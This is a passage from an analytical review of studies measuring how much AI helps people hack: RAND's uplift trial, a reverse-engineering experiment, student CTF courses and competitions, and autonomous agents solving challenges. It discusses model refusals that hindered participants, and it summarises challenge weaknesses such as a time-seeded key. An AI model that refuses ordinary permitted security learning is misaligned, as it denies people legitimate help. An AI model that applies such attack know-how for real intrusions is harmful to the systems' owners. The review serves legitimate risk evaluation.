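Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. On the usual reading of "2.2 times faster", a challenge that took the average novice 110 minutes without AI would take 50 minutes with it. Aguirre and colleagues note that the speed-up for novices is not statistically significant.

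A larger problem is that RAND assigned people to groups at random but could not control who finished, so those who finished with AI may be different kinds of people from those who finished without it. Comparing their times can make a helpful AI look harmful, or the reverse.

The table illustrates both errors with invented numbers. Each group has four people, the two groups are equally able, and the time limit is eight hours.

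| | AI cuts everyone's time by a quarter | AI misleads the two slower people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed without AI | 2, 4, 10, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 7.5 |
| Hours needed with AI | 1.5, 3, 7.5, 7.5 | 2, 4, over 8, over 8 |
| Average among finishers without AI | 3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Average among finishers with AI | 4.9 hours | 3 hours |
| Average without AI, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.9 hours |
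| Average with AI, counting non-finishers as 8 hours | 4.9 hours | 5.5 hours |

In the left-hand column, AI speeds everyone up and lets two slow people finish. Their long times count toward the average, so the AI group appears slower. In the right-hand column, AI helps nobody and prevents two people from finishing. The average then excludes their times, so the AI group appears 1.6 times faster.

RAND's completion figures suggest that AI changed who finished, especially among novices. AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, so at least 18% of the novices who finished it with AI would not have finished without AI. The share is that low only if every novice with AI finished. If 38% did, it would be 18 out of 38, or nearly half. These people have no counterparts among the finishers in the control group. For technical participants, the minimum is only 5%,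 so the distortion may differ between the tiers, and it is risky to conclude from the figures of 2.2 and 1.4 that novices gained more speed.

The error could make the 2.2 speed-up too low or too high. If the extra finishers were slow people who only just finished, the true speed-up for novices who would have finished anyway was larger. If the chatbot gave the extra finishers quick answers to questions they could never have solved alone, they lowered the AI group's average time, and the true speed-up was smaller.

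Meta could compare each person's own two times, but a trial with separate groups needs to include everyone, even those who didn't finish. The last two rows of the table do this by counting non-finishers as having used the full eight hours, which gives the right answer in both cases. Researchers can also plot the share of each group that has finished after each hour and compare the two curves with the log-rank test. This test suits RAND's design better than Meta's because RAND's two groups contain different people.

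### Refusals

Half of the approximately 78 participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40%, or about one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

Sending three more messages may take only a few minutes of an eight-hour session. Refusals could hinder participants much more if they led them to abandon a promising approach or accept a vague answer, but RAND's summary doesn't include how often this happened or a breakdown by model. The three companies set their own rules about hacking, so a participant's chance of a refusal may have depended heavily on which model they used.

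Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would give a misleading estimate of how much refusals hindered people. Someone stuck on the first question asks harmless things about how networks work, while someone close to breaking in may ask for working attack code. Refusals would then be most common among the most successful participants and could even appear to help them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to assign some people to a model with its safeguards and others to the same model without them.

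Refusals may account for part of the difference between what the models could do and what RAND's participants achieved. Meta avoided refusals by using an unfiltered model, Llama 3 405B, and still found no significant uplift. But that model was older and Meta's participants had much less time, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how much refusals affected RAND's results.

Safeguards seem to have been less of an obstacle in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of AI users reported little or no difficulty with them. However, the two figures measure different things. Someone who was refused once and got an answer after rewording the request would count towards RAND's 50%, but might report little difficulty overall.

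### How well the trial supports RAND's recommendations

Aguirre and colleagues make seven recommendations. The best supported is that researchers should concentrate on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, so a test of the whole attack had little chance of detecting help with any one part.

An improvement of a given number of percentage points raises an attacker's overall chance of success most when it comes at the hardest step. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance at each of three steps and a 10% chance at a fourth, which gives a 5.1% chance of completing the attack. Raising one of the easy steps to 90% increases this to only 5.8%, while raising the hard step to 20% doubles it to 10.2%. The onboarding uplift that RAND observed would therefore lead to many more attacks only if the opening steps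 were the main obstacle for novices. On the harder chains, the main obstacle may have been a later step.

RAND also wants researchers to standardise their measures of uplift. Meta's 22% cannot currently be compared directly with RAND's 18 points. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists shared libraries of standard tasks among the solutions that researchers are beginning to adopt. Researchers would need to replace these libraries regularly, since a task that is too hard one year may be too easy the next.

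Another recommendation is to make human studies a routine part of security testing. The trial shows that a government can commission one, but its results alone don't establish that every model needs one. RAND collected data for about five months and published the results four months later, by which time newer models were available. Tests of a model working alone remain common, partly because they are faster. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, even though it had commissioned RAND's trial to study that question.

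RAND's proposal that regulators require developers to report uplift is a policy judgement, and mostly non-significant results from one trial cannot show whether the rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. A stronger argument for the rule is that developers know their models best and can test them before release. But the rule would produce useful information only if it also specified the tasks, the comparison group and the figures to report.

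RAND recommends that AI developers prevent their models from enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. The onboarding result weakly supports the concern about new attackers. It also suggests that prevention would be difficult, because the first steps of an attack require the same basic knowledge that students need. For instance, the work behind *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* led to an online series that teaches people to solve capture-the-flag challenges with AI agents. A model that refused to explain the basics would block these learners as well as attackers. The trial did not test whether continuing to develop advanced capabilities would help defenders.

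RAND advises companies to keep fixing known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers who persist for longer with AI. Fixing known vulnerabilities is sensible whatever the trial found. The advice about persistence depends on the part of the onboarding explanation that says AI keeps people motivated, and RAND has not separated the effect of motivation from that of skill. Companies could reasonably prepare for more persistent attackers as a precaution, but the trial has not established that AI makes attackers more persistent.

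Finally, RAND calls for AI developers and the teams that track real attackers to build a database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. The trial included no real attacks, so the database could provide evidence that the trial didn't. But if it showed that criminals who use AI break into more systems, AI might not be the cause, because capable criminals might simply adopt new tools sooner.

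## A controlled experiment on reverse engineering

Reverse engineering software means working out what it does without its source code, the readable text that programmers write. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and many companies distribute only those instructions, which usually lack the programmers' comments and their names for functions and variables. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI tools for reverse engineering, traces the term to the mid-1900s, when military and industrial teams analysed captured equipment.

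Attackers reverse engineer programs to find flaws or remove copy protection. EURECOM, a French research institute, lists defensive uses for reverse engineering, including analysing malware, looking for weaknesses and investigating digital crimes. A tool that makes programs easier to understand can therefore help both attackers and defenders. Some attacks need no reverse engineering, as in Meta's study, where an attacker could get into either machine with an exposed password.

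RAND advised researchers to study the individual steps that hold attackers back. Basque and colleagues had already done this for reverse engineering, which is slow and depends heavily on expertise. They presented their experiment in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), where their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award.

### The survey and the two programs

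Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used AI for reverse engineering, 43% of them students. About two-thirds of respondents found AI useful some of the time, and about a quarter found it useful in general. The most common use was summarising what a function (a named block of code) does, which 64% had tried. Only 17% had used AI to look for vulnerabilities.

The researchers then built the most common uses into a plugin for IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering tool. IDA Pro's decompiler reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program. Participants could right-click on a function to send the AI a ready-made request or type their own questions in a chat box.

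Thirteen experienced reverse engineers helped to design two capture-the-flag programs for the experiment. Each had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code.

- **RPC** is a server that carries out commands sent over a network. Only the administrator can load the file containing the flag. The server uses the time to generate the key that protects the administrator's password, so an attacker can guess it.
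- **Secrets** stores encrypted files for several users. A flaw in one command lets any user read a scrambled version of the administrator's encryption key. The key depends on only two bytes, which allows 65,536 possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Participants could read the code but not run it. They had to explain in writing how to get the flag, without actually getting it.

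Basque and colleagues excluded three of the 51 participants, two for inadequate answers and one for running a program. The remaining 48, half self-described novices and half self-described experts, worked for over 109 hours in total and sent the AI 1,517 queries. The experts averaged six years of reverse-engineering experience and the novices two, so "novice" here did not mean someone who had never analysed a program.

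Each participant worked on one program with AI and the other without it. The order of the programs and the choice of which came with AI were random, so practice should not have systematically favoured the AI, as it could have in Meta's study. Participants chose from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4o as the default for anyone unsure. The published results combine all five models.

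People worked remotely at times that suited them, so nobody could stop them from opening a chatbot on another device during the session without AI.

### How comprehension was scored

Two researchers independently scored each written answer from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven checkpoints and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 individual points. Basque and colleagues do not say whether the scorers knew which answers came from sessions with AI.

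The experiment's main measure is the understanding rate, which is the score divided by the time taken in minutes. Someone who earned 4 points in 50 minutes would have a rate of 0.08.

The checkpoints may have favoured the AI. Five of the 14 across the two programs were for naming a standard algorithm, such as Base64 or AES, and the models were particularly good at recognising these. On RPC, a participant could earn five points by naming three algorithms, mentioning encryption and identifying the operation that reads the flag, without noticing how to become the administrator. An attacker needs to know how the server encodes messages, but could not get the flag with that knowledge alone.

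### Results for novices and experts

Novices averaged about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a statistically significant increase (98.55% using the unrounded averages, p = 0.03). Experts improved slightly, but not significantly. In Meta's trial, experts had also gained less than novices, and RAND estimated a larger uplift for novices than for technical participants.

Basque and colleagues give an effect size of 0.38 for novices. They call it "medium", which implies that it is Cliff's delta. A delta of 0.38 means that, if there are no ties, a randomly chosen novice session with AI would have a higher rate than one without AI about 69% of the time and a lower rate about 31% of the time.

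The evidence for the novice gain is weaker than the near-doubling suggests. Basque and colleagues say they correct for multiple comparisons, but they do not say whether the p-value of 0.03 is corrected. If it is not, correcting for just the two main comparisons, one for novices and one for experts, would probably raise it to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, they treated sessions with and without AI as if they came from different people, which can hide a real effect, as it could in Meta's analysis.

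An uneven split between the programs could also have affected the result, because novices scored higher on RPC (3.79 on average) than on Secrets (2.46). But if 16 of the 24 novices had used AI on RPC, this would have raised the AI group's average score by only about 15% relative to the other group, which could not explain most of the 98% gain.

The published results do not separate the AI's effect on scores from its effect on time, so it is unclear whether novices understood more or finished sooner. Across all sessions, novices averaged about 3.1 points in 70 minutes. If a typical novice took 70 minutes in both sessions, doubling the rate would raise the score from about 2.1 points to 4.2. If the score stayed at 3.1, it would cut the time from about 94 minutes to 47. The first change might let someone attack a program they could not otherwise have understood, while the second would let them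 do the same work faster.

Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and concluded that AI brought novices to expert level. This may be roughly true of the averages, but not of every novice. When they ranked all 48 participants by their understanding rate with AI, five novices were in the top ten, but nine were in the bottom ten. If novices and experts were equally good with AI, nine or more novices would land in the bottom ten only about 0.5% of the time.

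A smaller experiment did not establish a benefit. *REx86* (2025) describes a trial in which students on a malware course had three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless imitation of malware. The success rate was 53% with a model specially trained for the task, 31% with the ordinary version and 33% without AI. None of the differences was significant, and the group without AI contained only nine people. The researchers also excluded 17 students because of poor earlier coursework. If AI helps weaker students most, this would have removed some of those likely to benefit.

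### Summaries, names and standard algorithms

| AI feature | Queries |
|---|---|
| Summarise a function | 625 |
| Suggest a function name | 328 |
| Suggest variable names | 287 |
| Explain a library function | 84 |
| Identify a known function | 84 |
| Free chat | 75 |
| Find vulnerabilities | 34 |

Summaries were most useful when participants acted on them. Participants who more often asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates (correlation 0.40, p = 0.01). The same was true of those who more often asked for variable names and then renamed the function (0.42, p = 0.01), but this sequence occurred only 19 times, compared with 154 for the first.

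Having the AI write the names directly was less useful. With AI, experts added an average of 84 names, comments and data types to a program, up from 54, and novices added 67, up from 41. These averages imply increases of 56% and 63%, less than the "at least 66%" in the study's abstract. People who added more of this information by hand tended to understand the program better, but the amount that the AI added had no significant relationship with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes a person decide what the code does, but it may also be that people can name more things once they understand a program.

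The AI's names were most accurate for standard algorithms:

| Type of function | Correct names from AI | Correct names from people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 functions containing known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 other functions | 57% | 65% |

Basque and colleagues call the first difference significant but report a p-value of 0.4, which would not be significant. It may be a misprint for 0.04. The second difference was not significant.

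Experts may have gained so little overall because the effect of AI varied by function. With AI, they worked through four functions containing standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but spent much longer on two functions that the designers had written specially for the programs. Reluctance to use the AI is unlikely to explain the small gain, since experts sent nearly as many queries as novices (728 against 789).

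*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) also found that plausible names can mislead. Forty people were given short pieces of decompiled code, some with names and types generated by a machine-learning tool called DIRTY. People with these annotations were not significantly more accurate or faster. On one question, DIRTY had swapped the labels of two inputs. Nearly half of those who saw the swapped labels answered incorrectly, while almost everyone without them answered correctly. Those who got it right had checked how the code used each input. A person using names suggested by a chatbot faces the same risk, although DIRTY is not a chatbot.

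Nine of the top ten performers made all their AI queries about a function the first time they looked at it. The top ten averaged 1.71 queries per function, compared with 3.43 for the bottom ten. They also used AI less on long functions. People who are stuck have more reason to keep asking, so these differences do not prove that asking fewer questions improves performance. Testing that would require randomly limiting some participants to one early query per function.

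### False vulnerability reports

Three participants reported a buffer overflow in RPC that did not exist. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than that area can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker take control. The AI had suggested the flaw to each of them when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The three spent at least 231% longer than average on the functions involved, and all submitted an incorrect solution early.

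Basque and colleagues report three hallucinations in 1,517 AI responses, or less than 1%. That figure understates the risk of asking AI to find vulnerabilities, because participants used that feature only 34 times. If all three hallucinations came from it, its rate was about one in eleven. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only errors that participants repeated in their final answers.

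People who made more use of the vulnerability finder tended to score lower (correlation −0.35, p = 0.01). Part of the reason may be that people turned to it when they were already struggling. The three false reports are more direct evidence of harm, since the researchers could trace each mistake to a particular suggestion.

AI did not lead to more mistaken answers overall. Twenty of the 96 written answers contained at least one misunderstanding, ten from sessions with AI and ten from sessions without it. EURECOM's summary of the experiment says that AI suggestions led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions, but that figure appears to include the ten mistaken answers from sessions without AI.

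Despite these problems, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the AI helped them understand functions faster. They included at least 20 of the 24 experts, although the experts' measured performance hardly changed.

### Why a gain on one step may not show up in a whole attack

The large gain for novices is compatible with RAND's finding of no clear uplift on complete attacks. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 50% chance of success at each of four steps, completes the whole attack about 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. A gain of 40 percentage points on one step therefore adds only about 5 points overall. Even if AI made that step certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 12.5%.

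Researchers would need about 20 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if they tested the single step, but about 500 per group if they tested the whole attack, far more than RAND had.

A 5-point gain could still matter outside an experiment. The attacker in this example succeeds 1.8 times as often, and so would have about 113 successes in a thousand attempts instead of 63.

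The 98% gain can't go directly into this calculation because it is a change in points per minute, not in the chance of success. If the gain came entirely from speed, its effect would depend on how much of the attack is reverse engineering. If a ten-hour attack included two hours of reverse engineering, doubling the speed of that part would save one hour, or 10% of the total.

This arithmetic shows that both results can be right, but it does not show why they differ. RAND also used newer models, different participants and different tasks.

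### How far the result extends

The experiment used only two programs, so it provides little evidence of how the benefit varies between programs. Both were small, and neither was obfuscated, meaning deliberately made hard to understand. Survey respondents said that AI was less effective on large or obfuscated programs, so the 2024 models may have helped less with much real software. The ban on running the programs also removed a common way to check an AI's suggestions. The three people who reported false flaws might have discovered their mistake with a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs.

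Basque and colleagues write that 81% of participants agreed that the programs were representative of real software and 87% agreed that they were similarly difficult, but their table of responses shows 31 of 48, or 65%, for both statements.

The experiment measured understanding and didn't require participants to break into anything. An attacker who could explain the weakness in RPC would still have to write code that guesses the key, logs in and sends the right commands. AI might help with that too, or most novices might fail at that step.

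*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine newer AI models on the same two programs. The models worked alone and could operate IDA Pro themselves. On each program, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all scored within one point out of seven of the ten best human performers. They took about 11 minutes, while the people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The programs' source code was already public, so some of the models may have seen it in training.

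## Students using AI in security courses and university competitions

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, security teachers were testing whether it could do their students' exercises. They worried that students would cheat or would finish the exercises without learning anything, so most of these studies are about teaching, not attacks. The studies are still relevant to uplift, because a computing student with little hacking practice is close to what Meta called a novice.

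### Early tests of chatbots on student exercises

In *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (2023), Tann, Liu and colleagues gave three free chatbots seven hacking challenges from the five usual competition categories. ChatGPT solved six, Google's Bard two and Microsoft's Bing one. No students took part. The researchers typed the questions themselves, ran the suggested commands and pasted the output back into the chat. The study therefore measured only the chatbots' answers, though the researchers concluded that chatbots offer "a significant advantage" in coursework and competitions.

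A beginner might have got less out of the same chatbots. In the challenge Tann and colleagues describe most fully, ChatGPT named two known flaws after reading a scan's output, and the researchers then asked for an example of how to use one of them. A beginner would have had to know to ask this next.

*Friend or Foe* (Pieterse, 2024) reported nearly the opposite result. Pieterse tried five challenges from the qualifying round of a South African student competition with ChatGPT and solved none. Bing Chat, which could search the web, did no better. Each time, she picked a term from the challenge, asked what it was, and then asked how to act on the answer. Two attempts ended in a long list of options with no sign of which was right, and the other three reached a dead end. In one of those three, ChatGPT recognised a scrambled password but refused to explain how to crack it.

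Both studies used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so the difference between six out of seven and none out of five must come mostly from the challenges and how the researchers prompted it. Pieterse also cites a Japanese experiment in which Satake and Otsuka used ChatGPT to get 48 of the 64 flags in picoCTF 2022, a competition for school pupils. The results for these similar chatbots vary too widely for any one of them to be a good estimate of how much a typical student would gain.

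Later studies of this kind did not measure students either. In *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course* (2023), teaching staff found that a student could get good grades by copying ChatGPT's answers into a report. *Towards Supporting Penetration Testing Education with Large Language Models* (2025) compared several models on 15 teaching tasks, from scanning a network to covering one's tracks, and rated their answers against expert opinion.

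### Classroom studies

The largest classroom study, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), followed 309 students in a 15-week university course in spring 2025. The researchers added an AI tutor to the course, which set 396 capture-the-flag challenges ranging from basic Linux commands to exploiting memory errors. The challenges made up 80% of the grade. In the end-of-semester survey, 78% of respondents said they had started with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity.

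The tutor used GPT-4o and had access to the student's latest saved file and recent commands, but not to the solutions. It was instructed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students sent it 142,526 queries, an average of 461 per student. Only 3.5% of the queries were direct requests for a solution.

Tompkins and colleagues sorted the conversations into three styles. "Short" conversations were brief and had a single purpose. "Proactive" ones tended to begin with a focused question. In "reactive" ones, the student tended to start out confused and then keep submitting code and error messages. Proactive conversations had completion rates at least as high as reactive ones in all nine parts of the course. The gap was under 1 percentage point on introductory material and 14.3 points on the most advanced.

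A student who can ask a focused question probably already understands the challenge better, so this does not show that asking focused questions helps students finish. The statistical model accounts for differences in students' overall ability, but not for a student understanding some challenges better than others. The gap may also be small on introductory material simply because most students complete it, which leaves little room for a difference.

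The course had no control group without the tutor, so it is unclear whether the tutor raised completion rates. It would have been hard to keep a control group away from AI, since only eight of the 293 students in the survey said they never used it outside the course.

Tompkins and colleagues know of no earlier study of AI tutors in hands-on hacking exercises, and controlled classroom experiments in this field are rare. The malware exercise in *REx86* had a control group of only nine students. Other studies compare students who all have AI. *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) examines students who used ChatGPT to fix vulnerabilities, a defensive task. Those who used it in a wider range of ways tended to get higher grades, even after the researchers accounted for cybersecurity expertise. The sample was small, and the researchers present the result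 as a hypothesis for controlled studies to test.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* follows one novice, who was one of the paper's two authors. She had run computer systems for about six years but had never entered a CTF. Over almost a year, she attempted challenges with CAI, an AI agent that coordinates hacking tools and can work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Her co-author analysed her written reflections and concluded that the agent had made it easier to start because it gave her an overview and a structure to follow.

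They also compared her results on five challenges from Austria's national competition with the self-reported results of 29 people who had tried the same challenges. About half of the 29 already used AI for individual tasks such as coding, so this was not a comparison with people working without AI. The researchers did not run a significance test because one person cannot represent novices in general.

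### Performing with AI and learning from it

Most of these studies measure what students achieve while they have the AI. Teachers care more about what students can do afterwards, and AI can improve the first while worsening the second. Suppose students with a chatbot solve 80% of the exercises in a course, while students without one solve 60%. A month later, everyone takes a test without AI, and the first group solves 45% of it and the second 55%. In this example, the chatbot raised scores on the exercises by 20 percentage points but lowered scores on the later test by 10.

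Experiments outside cybersecurity have found this pattern or something close to it:

- Tompkins and colleagues cite a large experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on unassisted exams than students who had never had access. A tutor designed to support learning could reduce the harm.
- Tang and colleagues cite an introductory programming study by Zhou and colleagues. AI-generated hints helped students fix errors, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers took the hints away.
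- *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* cites an experiment on learning an unfamiliar software library. People who used AI learned less and did not finish significantly faster.

It is still unclear whether hacking students lose out in the same way. Tompkins and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing their tutor to ask guiding questions, but they measured success by how many challenges students completed with the tutor available. To test learning, researchers would need to assign the tutor at random and later give everyone new challenges without AI.

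Performance with AI is often a more relevant measure for judging attacks than learning, because an attacker who can keep using a chatbot doesn't need to learn anything from it. Learning matters more if the attacker loses access or the model refuses to help.

### A 24-hour competition at William & Mary

Tang and colleagues, from the university William & Mary and IBM Research, ran a 24-hour competition on campus, which put competitors under more pressure than a semester-long course does. All 17 challenges were new, so players could not find published solutions and models could not have seen them in training. Nine challenges were easy, six medium and two hard, worth 7,700 points in total. Most were about as difficult as those in CSAW, a university competition, or slightly harder.

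Of the 95 entrants, 41 joined the study. Thirty-four of them were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF before. Participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that Tang and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Thirty-eight participants exchanged 2,299 messages with it in 168 chats.

Participants thought less of AI after the competition. Their estimate of how many challenges it would help them solve fell by 0.47, and only 44% still planned to use AI for security work. They complained of refusals, faulty reasoning, invented details and code that did not run.

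They also used the assistant differently than they had expected. Beforehand, 80% said they would work by trial and error, and most said they would refine answers together with the AI. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Most had also said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant replying with its output was 23 seconds. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. The challenges' designer, who reviewed some of the chats, thought these players had ended up doing little more than passing text between the AI and the computer.

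Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that teams delegated larger tasks to the AI as the competition went on. In their appendix, they report this pattern only for lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience. Higher-scoring teams instead handed whole challenges to the AI at the start, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into smaller tasks.

#### Prompting and missing context

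Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, against 27% for those with less. They were also more likely to use recognised prompting techniques (66% against 23%). The best participants told the assistant what they had noticed, such as a deliberate delay in a server's replies, and included the relevant error messages. Weaker participants often gave it only the challenge text, then followed a wrong idea for a long time.

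Many refusals also came from how participants worded their requests. People with little AI experience accounted for 91% of these refusals. One participant asked for a person's social security number without explaining that this was part of an exercise.

Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context limited what people achieved more than the models' reasoning did. The chats make this plausible, but two problems weaken the evidence. First, they measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone who had solved more than ten had experience with both security challenges and prompting, and the study cannot separate the two. Second, a single researcher classified all the chats, but later reclassified 50 of them to check consistency.

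The figures on experience and scores are also hard to reconcile. Tang and colleagues report that 64% of people with low CTF expertise but high AI expertise achieved medium or high scores, which they take as a sign that AI can fill gaps in knowledge. They also report that only three people had high CTF expertise and low AI expertise. Their participant table lists 22 people with low CTF expertise and 22 with low AI expertise. If only three of the 22 with low AI expertise had high CTF expertise, the other 19 were low on both. That leaves three people with low CTF expertise and high AI expertise, and 64% of three is not a whole number. Tang and colleagues may have used different cut-offs in different places.

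Another doubtful figure concerns "answer shopping", in which players repeatedly submit the same challenge in the hope of a better reply. The lowest-scoring teams often did this. Tang and colleagues say it succeeded only 13% of the time, but in their appendix they define the same figure as the share of cases that ended in failure.

Some beginners used the assistant well. One participant with no experience in any CTF subject kept asking it for explanations and applied the answers to new tasks. This person solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among those with no experience. The participant credited the AI with several of the solutions and said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

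#### Why this competition cannot give an uplift figure

Tang and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI. The other 54 entrants could not serve as one because they had not joined the study or been randomly assigned to work without AI.

Comparing experienced and inexperienced AI users does not show how much AI helped either group. The observed success rates of 62% and 27% are consistent with very different uplifts, depending on how each group would have done without AI. The table shows two hypothetical examples.

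| | More AI experience | Less AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success with AI | 62% | 27% |
| First possibility: success without AI | 60% | 5% |
| Resulting uplift | 2 points | 22 points |
| Second possibility: success without AI | 30% | 25% |
| Resulting uplift | 32 points | 2 points |

AI mainly helps the inexperienced in the first case and the experienced in the second. It could even have harmed one of the groups. The participant who felt unable to solve the challenges alone may have been right, but people in Meta's study were poor judges of how much the chatbot had helped them.

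The competition is more useful for explaining how AI help can fail. A trial such as RAND's can show that uplift was small without showing why. The chats that Tang and colleagues studied suggest that people may get little help because they don't know what to ask or what to tell the model. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants in a trial an hour of training in prompting.

#### Autonomous agents on the same challenges

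Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the 17 challenges without human help. They combined four agent programs with the three models available in CTFriend, making 12 configurations. Each configuration had up to three attempts per challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each configuration solved.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
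|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's CTF agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The private agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues put its cost at $96.32 in their introduction and $95.32 later, and their costs by category add up to about $95. They say it reached its score after roughly four hours of running time, but their average times per challenge imply almost 15 hours for all 17, so the four-hour figure seems to leave out most of the time it spent on challenges it failed.

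Second place was the best of 12 results and shouldn't be read as typical. The next two configurations would have come third and fifth, and the weakest solved one challenge. The human teams included people using CTFriend, so the ranking compares agents working alone with people, many of whom had AI help.

Tang and colleagues' strongest evidence that people were the bottleneck is that agents using the same models succeeded. But the two best agents, unlike the chatbot, could also install tools and run commands directly. With Sonnet 4.5, the number of solved challenges ranged from 3 to 12 depending on the agent program, although no human wrote prompts during any of these runs. Access to tools matters, so some of the difference between the agents and the chatbot users may come from tools rather than prompting.

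Agents did better than people on cryptography and forensics, where they could often write and run a short program. People solved about 10 percentage points more of the reverse-engineering challenges than agents did. An agent could waste its entire budget on an obstacle that a person would have worked around. In one reverse-engineering challenge, the private agent kept trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine that didn't have one.

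The private agent's developers later went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. For the program that needed a screen, a person told the agent to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. The agent solved two of the five, which raised its score to 5,700, enough that it would have won the competition.

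This is a gain of 16% over the agent alone, but it does not measure how much the agent helped the developers, because nobody recorded what they could have done without it. The developers also knew which challenges the agent had failed, and they had specialist knowledge of both the agent and reverse engineering. A novice might not have spotted what had gone wrong.

Tang and colleagues suggest that competition organisers add challenges that are fair to people but awkward for agents, such as ones where the player must wait for a service to change. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), by another group that runs a competition programme, examines the problem through case studies, interviews and observation of the CTF community.

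### The CSAW competitions

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* describes an AI-centred contest within CSAW, held from 2023 to 2025 across the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. The organisers wanted to know how much of the work a team should hand over to AI. The contest grew from 33 participants in 2023 to 299 in 2025.

The main comparison comes from the 2025 standard track, which gave teams ten days to solve 16 challenges. Every team had to use AI and submit records showing how it had found each flag. Teams chose their own models, most often Claude or GPT, and one of three ways of working:

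- **Human-in-the-loop:** people talked to a model, decided what to try and ran the tools.
- **Agent:** people built or adapted an agent, which then worked without their help.
- **Hybrid:** an agent did some of the work and people stepped in at certain points.

| | Human-in-the-loop | Agent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Average challenges solved | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Median | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |
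| Range | 1 to 8 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 9 |

The human-in-the-loop average may be slightly too low. The organisers also list how many teams solved each challenge, and those counts add up to 54 solutions for the 17 teams, or 3.2 each. The counts for the other two groups match their averages.

Five teams are far too few to establish that agents are better, and teams that can build an agent probably know more about programming and security. The organisers acknowledge this and warn against treating the difference as an effect of autonomy. The scoring rules may also have attracted strong teams to agents, because half the marks were for creativity and teams could earn extra credit for autonomous systems.

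The averages also leave out teams that solved nothing. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took some part, even if they only posted a message in the event's chat, and 22 made a valid submission with at least one solved challenge. Nobody knows how the other 16 active teams would have divided among the three ways of working. If six of them had built agents that solved nothing and the other ten had worked with a chatbot and solved nothing, the agent average would fall to 1.4 and the human-in-the-loop average to 2.0, reversing their order. The organisers also remarked that agent and hybrid teams had a higher minimum score, but this is less informative because the table would have left out any agent that failed completely.

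Differences between types of challenge are even less certain. Hybrid teams solved 44% of the reverse-engineering challenges, human-in-the-loop teams 12% and agent teams none. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that agents struggle with reverse engineering and benefit from human guidance, but the agent figure comes from only two teams and three challenges.

The organisers used GPT-5.2 to classify 48 conversations from the human-in-the-loop teams. It labelled 29 "AI-dependent", meaning the model led the problem-solving, and found that the person led or shared the reasoning in only eight. The AI-dependent conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, and the collaborative ones about ten. Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern resembles the delegation at William & Mary.

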